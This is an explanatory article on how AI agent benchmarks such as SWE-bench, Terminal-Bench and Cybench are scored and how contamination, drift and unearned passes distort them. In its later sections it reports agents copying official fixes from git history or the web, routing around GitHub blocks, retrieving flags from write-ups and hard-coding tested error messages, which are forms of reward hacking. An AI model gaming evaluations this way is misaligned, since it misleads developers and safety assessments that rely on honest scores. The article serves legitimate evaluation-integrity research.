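# Contamination, drift and false positives in the evaluation of AI agents

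## How an agent evaluation produces a score

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and use the results to choose its next step. An agent evaluation gives the agent a task and a computer to work on, and software then checks whether the agent succeeded. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. People usually quote the result as the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeded.

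These percentages help determine which models are considered safe to release. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in its models under its Preparedness Framework, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists the coding benchmark SWE-bench among the evaluations that informed the company's risk level for model autonomy. OpenAI later warned in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer makes that a system is safe enough to deploy. A dangerous capability can go unnoticed if a score is too low, and an inflated score can credit a model with skills it lacks or a training method with progress it did not produce.

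### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a useful example because several later coding benchmarks copy its format. Its tasks come from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug in a project opens an issue describing it. A developer who has a fix submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code, often with new tests to show that the bug is gone. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. After checking that everything ran, they had 2,294 tasks.

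One of these concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had found that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue is only a few lines long. It contains the code that triggers the crash and the resulting error message, in which the variable `kern` is described as "referenced before assignment". This means the function tries to read `kern` before giving it a value.

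To turn this into a task, the benchmark's builders rewind the project to the base commit, the snapshot of the code from which the human developer started. They split the developer's pull request in two. The changes to the program become the reference solution, which SWE-bench papers call the gold patch, and the changes to the test files become the hidden tests. The builders run those tests on the broken code, apply the reference solution, and run them again. They discard the task unless at least one test goes from failing to passing. For the SymPy bug, the developer added a line to the tests that checks whether `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the right expression. Other tests, called regression tests, pass both before and after the fix and are there to catch a repair that breaks something else. The median task has 51 regression tests.

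The harness, the software that runs the whole evaluation, then starts a container, which is an isolated computing environment holding the old code and the other software it needs. The agent receives the text of the issue and access to the code. It does not see the tests or the reference solution, and Jimenez and colleagues also left out comments posted after work on the pull request began, because they might reveal the fix. In a plausible run on the SymPy task, the agent searches the repository for `kernS`, reads the function, runs the user's example to reproduce the crash, edits a few lines, runs the example again and stops. Finding the right place to edit is a good part of the work, because the average SWE-bench codebase has about 438,000 lines, not counting tests, and the average reference solution adds or removes 33.

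The harness grades only the agent's edits, which it stores as a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. In Jimenez and colleagues' procedure, it then resets the repository to the base commit, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved if every fail-to-pass test and every regression test passes. A required test that is missing from the results counts as failed, and a patch that the harness cannot apply scores zero. There is no partial credit, so an agent that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated function gets the same result as an agent that did nothing.

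Models do not produce the same output every time, so a score also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. The chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes is usually written pass@k. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. If an agent solves a task half the time, its pass@1 on that task is 50% and its pass@3 is 87.5%.

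### What each part contributes

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts of this process, and most evaluators use similar terms. The most confusing term is "harness", which some writers use for the program around the model and others for the software that runs the evaluation. Here the program around the model is called the scaffold, and "harness" always means the software that sets up each task, runs the agent, records what happens and has the result graded.

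The *task* defines success. It consists of an instruction and a criterion, which can differ in what they require. If the tests check for something that the instruction never mentions, the agent cannot pass through skill alone. The *environment* is the container with its files, installed software, time and memory limits and, in some benchmarks, an internet connection. It limits what the agent can do and sometimes what it can find out.

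The *model* chooses the next step, and the *scaffold* carries it out. The scaffold supplies the prompt and tools, runs each command, returns the output to the model and ends the attempt when it reaches the turn limit. Scaffolds for the same task can differ greatly. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues used a minimal one, in which a search routine selected some files and the model wrote a patch in one pass without running anything. A present-day coding agent works through the repository step by step. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic points out. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish one leaderboard for whole systems of any design and another, "Bash Only", for comparing models.

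The score can also depend on the servers that run the model, which evaluators usually reach over the internet through a company. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, has encountered providers that return empty or truncated answers. If the harness records those as failed attempts, the score falls even though the model has not changed.

The *grader* determines whether an attempt passed. In SWE-bench it is a set of tests. In other evaluations it may be a second language model that compares the answer with written criteria, or a check on the state in which the agent left the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

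The *transcript* is the full record of one attempt, including every message, tool call and output. It doesn't affect the score in SWE-bench, because the tests run only on the finished code. But it is the best evidence of how the agent passed, and some evaluators change the result because of it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has people review suspicious runs and re-score them where necessary, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

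A question-and-answer test is much simpler than an agent evaluation. For each of the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the model needs only the question, four possible answers and an instruction to pick one. A few lines of code extract the chosen letter and compare it with the key. The test is not perfectly uniform, because evaluators word the instruction differently and choose different settings for the randomness of the output, as Epoch AI notes. But it involves no leftover files, software installation or web pages that could change the result. An agent, by contrast, can change the environment that helps determine its score. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that the freedom to execute code, which lets an agent do real work, also gives it many more unintended ways to pass.

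### The benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench has two important descendants. SWE-bench Verified, from 2024, consists of 500 of the original tasks. To select them, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the originals for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three people judging each task. For a time, AI companies reported a Verified score with nearly every major model release. SWE-bench Pro is newer and harder. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) assembled its 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. They published 731 of the tasks, kept 858 private as a later check, and took the remaining 276 from code they had bought from startups. Pro uses the same two kinds of tests as SWE-bench, but also gives the agent a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. OpenAI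 later found many defective tasks in both Verified and Pro.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of technical work at the command line, such as building the Linux kernel or training a machine-learning model. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model, describes the format. Each task comes with its own container, an instruction in plain language and a hidden set of checks. The agent types commands until it considers the job finished. The checks then run in the same container, so everything the agent changed is still there, whereas in the original SWE-bench procedure only the patch goes forward to grading. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 have 89 tasks. The maintainers now revise the benchmark continuously and have reached version 4.0.

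*Cybench* (2024) tests cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag exercises, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The agent has to find and exploit a weakness to recover a secret string, called the flag, and the grader checks whether the string is correct.

METR's time-horizon suite reports a length of time instead of a percentage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs the agent six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which P(success)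 is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks in METR (2026). A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

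### Where a score can go wrong

In the SymPy case, the harness records only that certain tests passed after it applied a certain patch. People draw much broader conclusions from a few hundred such results, for instance that a model can fix bugs in real software. A score has *construct validity* if it measures what it is said to measure, and statisticians have begun to use the term for AI benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offer diagnostic plots for judging the construct validity of METR's horizons. A related idea is *external validity*, which is whether a result carries over to situations outside the test.

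For an evaluation to be valid in this sense, someone has to say what it was meant to test. NIST uses the evaluator's intent as the standard. On this view, a solution that bypasses what the evaluator wanted to test makes the score less meaningful, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was taking a shortcut. This seems the right standard for measurement, and it is practical because evaluators don't have to determine what the model "knew".

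*Training contamination* is exposure of a model to test tasks or their answers during training, before the harness starts. For example, the fix to `kernS` is in SymPy's public repository, and a model that trained on it may write it from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Training contamination also affects question-and-answer tests.

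*Run-time contamination* is access to the answer during the test, through the environment or the tools that the scaffold provides. For example, a repository's history may still include later changes to the code, and an agent that searches it can read the official fix. Blocking this access does not remove training contamination, because the answer is already in the model.

*Drift* is a change over time that moves scores without a change in capability. The task set, the environment, the grader and the served model can all change between two measurements. In the typical case, a task downloads software from the internet, the software changes after the benchmark's release, and a solution that used to work no longer does. Terminal-Bench (2026) had to repair tasks for this reason. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) lists drifting environments as one of three places where defects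 build up, along with instructions and graders.

Contamination and drift are sources of error, while the remaining terms describe wrong verdicts by the grader. An *unearned pass*, or false positive, is an attempt that the grader accepts although the agent did not show the intended capability. For example, an agent could pass the new test by making `kernS` return the right expression for the one input in the bug report, while leaving the fault in place for every other input. A fix copied from the repository's history is also an unearned pass, even though the code is correct, because the evaluator wanted to know whether the agent could work the fix out.

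Some unearned passes come from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the setup instead of doing the task. The crudest form is rewriting the tests so that they always succeed. Others occur when an agent makes an honest but incomplete repair and the tests are too limited to detect what is missing.

A *false negative* is a correct solution that the grader rejects. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. An agent could reasonably respond by making the setting work. But the project's developers had decided to retire it, and a solution passes the hidden test only if it issues a warning saying so in the exact words they chose in a discussion the agent cannot see.

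## Answers the model learned in training

Tasks like the `kernS` bug come from public GitHub projects, and companies that train language models collect code from GitHub on a large scale. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) notes that GitHub repositories feature prominently in the training data of LLaMA, PaLM and Codex. Releasing a benchmark creates more copies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes how published tasks, patches, tests and discussions end up in training corpora, fine-tuning sets and prompt libraries. Solutions to security contests leak similarly, because players post write-ups of how they solved each challenge.

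A company can therefore train on test material without intending to, and a model can benefit without reciting a memorized answer. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make the diagram tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code, read type hints, which are labels for the kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. A model trained on later versions of pylint may pick that name because it seems natural for the project. The model would still have to write working code, and its transcript would show no sign of contamination. OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on problems they saw in training, because training gave them details that the task descriptions leave out.

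Someone who uses an agent to work on Django, a widely used web framework, benefits from what the model has learned about Django, so familiarity with a popular project is not a fault in itself. But it is a mistake to treat a score on popular projects as the success rate on code the model has never seen, such as a company's private software.

### OpenAI's probes of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has hidden tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that there was an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1. The model had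 apparently learned this from the release notes, so it could meet the unstated requirement without having memorized the fix.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details that only a model exposed to the task would be likely to know. It could rewrite the instructions and the question, supply the first words of the other model's reply, and change its approach after each answer.

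After every turn, a judging model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the answer and could have revealed it in a question, so a second judge checked every "strong" case for leaks. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task about validating usernames. It reproduced details of the task description word for word, the new search pattern from the fix, and the line numbers where the change belonged. A model probably could not work these out from an identifier. GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of an issue title, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess most of the fix from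 that hint, but GPT-5.2 also reproduced a check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. Opus named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code exactly. But the fix deletes those lines, which were already in Astropy's public code, where an agent working on the task could read them. The quotation proves only that Opus had learned the old code, and the question had already described the behaviour that the fix removed.

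OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions, but it gave examples and did not say how many tasks were affected. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The same probes found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference solution word for word. OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, as Jarmak records.

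### Ways to detect exposure

The most direct check is to search the training data for text from the benchmark, usually for long runs of words that occur in both. This requires access to the data, so only the developer can check a commercial model. The search misses paraphrases and translations. Its results can also be hard to interpret for coding tasks, because most of the text in a SWE-bench task is ordinary source code from a popular project. For example, finding SymPy's code in the training data does not establish that the data includes the version with the repaired `kernS`.

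A canary string makes the search easier. The benchmark's builders put a unique, meaningless sequence of characters in every file, and before training, developers discard any document that contains it. Outsiders can also ask a finished model to complete the string. If it can, some file from the benchmark was probably in its training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly by canary strings and password-protecting published datasets. But the string protects only the files that contain it. Someone who copies a task into a blog post may leave the string out, and the original pull request on GitHub never contained it.

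#### Tests based on probabilities

Membership tests look for traces of training in the model's own predictions. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token based on the ones before it. Text from the training data tends to contain fewer surprises. One well-known test, Min-K%, looks only at the least likely tokens in a passage. If E is the set containing the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

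score = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), summed over the tokens in E.

A score closer to zero means even the most surprising tokens were fairly predictable, which suggests the model has seen the passage. The test requires the model's token probabilities. Liang and colleagues ruled out such measures for commercial models because they could not access the models' internals.

Single passages give noisy results, so some methods combine the evidence from a whole dataset and compare it with similar text that the model has definitely not seen. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models and found that they were right in only 201 of 335 cases. One part of the study used amounts of text typical of a benchmark, and the model had trained on the suspect text in 16 of the 32 cases. The method that compares the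 suspect text with real unseen text was right in 28 cases, and a method that generates its own comparison text was right in 12. The third classified all 32 cases as contaminated, so it was right in 16.

Even the best method needs a comparison set that closely resembles the benchmark, because a difference in style or subject may look like a sign of training. This is a serious problem for SWE-bench, because the obvious comparison is with newer issues, which concern newer versions of the code. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable basis for saying a benchmark is clean.

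Later training can also hide the traces. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 8.8 percentage points higher than after the same training without the test questions. Several detectors, including Min-K%, could then tell seen from unseen questions moderately well. Given one of each, they identified the seen question about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

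Wang and colleagues then gave the model a short period of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good answers to practice problems. All ten detectors they studied became less accurate, even when the practice problems contained no test questions. The model still scored five points higher than one that had gone through both stages without the test questions. When they instead added the benchmark at the end of a reasoning model's training, most detectors did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning can also expose a model to test questions, and *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a detector and test set for that case.

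A negative result may also mean only that the audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive a rough formula for the number of items needed. Let α be the share of the benchmark that the model saw. Let e be the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting contamination, an audit needs about

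m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

items. Suppose a detector has e = 0.5 and the model saw a tenth of the benchmark. The audit then needs about 2,500 items, five times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. With 500 items, the detector reaches an 80% chance of success only if the model saw about 22% of them. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small audits, so these numbers are only a guide. Estimating e also requires comparable examples that the model is known to have seen and not seen, and outsiders rarely have these for a commercial model.

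#### Asking the model

Prompted recall, the approach OpenAI used, requires only the ability to send the model questions, but the results need a comparison because a model may infer an answer it has never seen. To make such comparisons, Liang and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, without any of the project's code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On issues from seven other popular Python projects, no model did better than 53%, according to the paper's summary.

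Some issues mention the file, so Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis without those issues. o3 still named the right file for 70% of the Verified tasks, compared with 50% of more recent issues from the same projects and 47% of issues from the other projects.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the functions that the human fix had changed and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also occurred in the real solution. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap on SWE-bench Verified, at 34.9%, compared with 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks and 18.2% on the more recent issues. In a third experiment, models saw only the code immediately before each change. They exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks.

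These 2025 results concern models that are now old, and the experiments are not equally convincing. File names often follow from the subject of an issue, and projects differ in how predictable their names are. A changed passage can be a single line, which a model might get right by chance, and Liang and colleagues did not repeat the third experiment on tasks outside SWE-bench. The second experiment is better evidence because the overlap drops by almost half between old and new issues from the same projects, though some functions are easier to predict than others.

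More recent models show the same pattern. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to the models piece by piece, starting with the broadest information, while human experts watched for the models to mention details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. Every model showed evidence of exposure on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, including cases where it named only the affected file or function. For more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual patch or tests.

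### How much exposure raises a score

These percentages don't measure how many points a model gained from exposure. A model that recalls the fix for a bug might have repaired it anyway, so exposure may not have raised its score. Exposure may also help a model that fails every recall test, for example by leading it to the right function name. Estimating the effect on the score requires a second measurement in which the model's memory is less useful.

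One way is to disguise the tasks. Chen and colleagues did this to SWE-bench Verified by rewording each issue, renaming the project's files, functions and classes, reordering definitions within files, and rewriting code near the bug without changing what it does. In one example, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. The software translates the agent's commands back to the original names, so the original tests can still grade the result. The table gives the percentage of tasks they reported as solved in a single attempt.

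| Model | Original tasks | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | not tested | 42.3 |

Gemini's results cover only the 300 tasks with the clearest evidence of exposure, which may help explain why its score fell the most. Rewording the issue made almost no difference. Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, and the agents spent more than 80% of their extra steps finding their way around the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and then submitted the same patch.

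The disguise might make the tasks harder for any model. Chen and colleagues tested this by applying it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This control is useful but small. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks the same model solved by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be about five tasks, a difference that chance could hide.

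The drop of 6 to 14 points is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much these models gain from familiar code, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from memorised fixes. It includes the advantage of knowing how a project is organised, and it excludes any memory that survives the renaming, for example if the model recognises the bug despite the new names.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, altered tasks more drastically by removing the tools needed to complete them. They report that GPT-5.5 still completed 223 of 1,036 such tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B 678. In 91 of 100 cases they checked, the model answered without calling any of the required tools. They suggest memorisation as one possible explanation. But the completion counts exactly match the number of tasks that each model did not flag as impossible. The counts may therefore include tasks that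 the model kept working on but did not complete, so they are poor evidence of how many answers the models remembered.

#### Comparing old tasks with new ones

The other approach is to compare tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) did this for cybersecurity. It ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two existing scaffolds on 180 old challenges in NYU CTF Bench, taken from contests held between 2017 and 2023. It also entered the agents in five live contests in 2025, before any solutions had been published. With up to three attempts at each challenge, the agents solved an average of 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both.

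Contamination is a plausible explanation, since solutions to many of the old challenges were online before the models' training cutoffs, but so is a difference in difficulty. Ratings on CTFtime, a site that tracks these contests, suggest that the two sets are broadly comparable in difficulty, but the ratings apply to whole contests rather than single challenges. Lee and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two effects.

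Lee and colleagues also ran one of the scaffolds on the old challenges with an added instruction not to use pre-trained knowledge about the assignment. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together had 49 successes in 360 without the instruction and 35 with it. Lee and colleagues attribute much of this drop to contamination. However, a model can't reliably ignore what it has memorized when told to, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge of security.

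Web access had a larger effect. When Lee and colleagues gave the same scaffold a search tool, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The transcripts contained 71 cases of run-time contamination, in which the agent tried to use existing solutions, and 63 of these involved copying a flag. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it.

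A gap between scores on old and new tasks is hard to interpret. In results from Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of the 110 newer tasks, a difference of almost 30 points. Disguising the Verified tasks lowered its score on them by 11 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from answers the model still remembered despite the disguise, but the new tasks could easily be harder, so the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to contamination.

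Transcripts can show how often an agent remembers the answer. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, traced the origin of flags in 1,435 attempts by six recent models at challenges from four public benchmarks, including Cybench. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a tool's output, as would be expected if the model had memorised it. Human reviewers found that the model had worked out the flag in 115 of these cases and recalled it in nine. The agents recovered 1,056 flags in all, so outright recall accounts for less than 1%. However, this analysis would count an agent as a genuine solver if it remembered the method from a write-up and then carried out the attack, and recalling a method may well be more common than recalling a flag.

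### Fresh and private tasks

Builders can also try to prevent exposure. *SWE-rebench* (2025) automatically collects new tasks from GitHub, and its leaderboard marks results as possibly contaminated if they include issues created before the model's release. The maintainers run every model themselves in the same simple scaffold. This makes the models easier to compare, although a model might score higher in a scaffold designed for it. SWE-bench-Live also adds new issues continuously.

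A benchmark that relies on new tasks needs a supply of them for as long as anyone uses it, because an issue that is new today may be in the next model's training data. Replacing the tasks also makes scores from different months hard to compare. Chen and colleagues add that these benchmarks remain small and cover a limited range of issues. Live contests end after a fixed time, and Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error.

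When a new issue comes from an old project, the fix is new, but the model may have learned almost all of the surrounding code. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by having experts write original tasks in unfamiliar codebases, instead of taking them from past pull requests. OpenAI also favours privately written tasks. It cites its own GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

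Keeping tasks private also makes them harder to check, because outside researchers cannot look for unfair tests and have to trust the owner's account of who has had access. The tasks may not stay private either, since testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. The evaluator therefore also needs an agreement that the company will not keep the tasks or train on them.

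## Answers the agent finds during the test

An agent can sometimes look up the answer to a task, even when the task is newer than every existing model. Benchmarks like SWE-bench use bugs that someone has already fixed. Suppose SymPy's developers fix a bug today and a benchmark builder turns it into a task tomorrow. No existing model can have trained on the fix, but an agent with internet access can download it with one command.

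In 2025, CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, used a language model to search its own transcripts for run-time contamination. People checked each successful case the model reported, and such cases were rare. But in one 2026 test of a newer model, the agent copied a published fix on more than half of the tasks.

### Where the answers are

Solutions to many Cybench challenges are on the public web. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of its challenge, searched the text for "HTB", which is part of the flag format, and submitted the flag it found. CAISI counted three successes of this kind by GPT-5 and one by o3 across 40 tasks, and none by other models. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) later found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, a count that is not limited to web lookups.

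Coding agents can find the solution on the project's own website. *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes a task that required a new module for Ansible, a tool for configuring computers automatically. GPT-5.6 Sol found the finished module on GitHub and saved it in its working copy. The attempt passed all three fail-to-pass tests, and the file's checksum matched the original's.

Blocking GitHub removes only the easiest way for agents to find answers online. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes what agents did at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, when GitHub was blocked. They tried web archives, the code host Bitbucket and package registries, the sites from which programmers install software. Some of these attempts failed.

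An agent may find the fix without the web, in the project's Git history. Git, the program that most projects use to track changes, stores every recorded version of the code in a hidden folder. When a builder copies a project and returns it to the base commit, only the visible files revert. Later commits, including the fix, stay in the folder unless the builder removes them. An agent can list them with `git log --all` and print one with `git show`. In a transcript from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 did this on a Django task from SWE-bench Verified. It found the official fix, remarked that the fix was "not yet in this codebase", and reproduced it, including the explanatory comments.

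Poolside noticed the problem when a model in training, Laguna M.1, gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks did not jump. The agent had been searching the repository's history for the reference solution, Adams and colleagues explain. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for passing, which it could do easily by reading the fix.

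Benchmark builders sometimes fail to remove all the later commits from a project's history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the software that prepared the SWE-bench Multilingual containers removed these commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. Agents could use a pull request number from the task description to find the fix. Security benchmarks can have the same weakness. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the harness kept the full history of bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent found the exact change it needed with a single search for the issue number.

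Agents can also find answers through package managers, the programs that install software. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software their tasks needed. o3 also used this access to get newer versions of the libraries it was supposed to repair, either from GitHub or by installing the latest release and reading its source code. CAISI found two passes of this kind among 498 tasks.

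Answers can also be in files left in the environment by accident. Agents in CAISI's tests found one Cybench flag in a configuration file. Sometimes the instruction reveals the solution. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or discarded 22 SWE-Bench Pro tasks for this reason. One of these tasks had told the agent which block of code to change and in which function.

### Scaffolds that supply the answer

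Sometimes the scaffold gives the agent the answer, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. Anyone can submit a scaffold to the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, and Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several that did this. One submission, Pilot, uploaded each task's folder of tests as part of the agent's setup. Its developers said this was an accident caused by code left over from their own testing. Another, OB-1, stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program, and its developers apologised publicly. The maintainers removed both from the leaderboard.

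ForgeCode, which was in first place in March 2026, is a less clear case. Stein and colleagues examined 364 of its transcripts and found that the agent was reading a file called `AGENTS.md`, a common name for a file of standing instructions to coding agents. On two tasks, the file clearly contained the graded answer. For one of them, it included a note that an earlier run had failed because it gave the wrong model name, along with the correct name. The agent copied that name into its answer and then checked it against the same file.

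Stein and colleagues estimated how much ForgeCode's score depended on its `AGENTS.md` files. Wherever a transcript mentioned `AGENTS.md`, they substituted the result from the next-best submission that used the same model. The score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would have put ForgeCode in 14th place. The drop probably overstates the effect of leaked answers, since a file can contain useful advice without containing the answer, and only two tasks had clear leaks.

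Stein and colleagues accuse the developers of cheating, but according to Terminal-Bench, the agent writes the file itself at the start of a run and in several cases had downloaded the solution from the internet. The maintainers changed the scores of those attempts to zero but did not announce a removal. The note about an earlier failed run looks more like feedback from a previous graded attempt than a downloaded solution, so both accounts may be true of different tasks.

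A benchmark's own scaffold can leak answers too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used the official scaffold for TAU-bench, whose tasks include airline customer service. The scaffold shows the model worked examples before it starts, and the file of examples contained test data. The researchers found this while analysing transcripts and discarded every result from the scaffold. They wrote that they might otherwise have published the inflated scores.

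### Cursor's study of SWE-Bench Pro

The most detailed study of lookup in coding tests is Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its own model, Composer. Jain describes an audit of 731 SWE-Bench Pro transcripts from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. An AI agent read each task and its full transcript, then decided whether the model had retrieved the known answer. The agent did not see whether the attempt had passed, so the outcome could not influence its decision.

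In 57% of the transcripts, Opus found the accepted pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9% it took the fix from the repository's history. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. A few agents obtained the grading material. One found a web page with the hidden tests and the reference solution, and another got the hidden tests and hard-coded the exact error message they checked for.

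Cursor then built a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, the harness deletes the project's history and creates a new repository with a single commit. It restores the history only for grading. It also blocks internet access, except to a list of package registries from which agents may install software. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

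Jain also gives results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains similar tasks in several programming languages. The table shows some of these results, in percent, with each model at the highest effort setting reported.

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
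| GPT-5.4 | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 is almost three points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness and more than four points behind it in the strict one. Run-time contamination can therefore change which model looks better and put models that don't look up the fix at a disadvantage.

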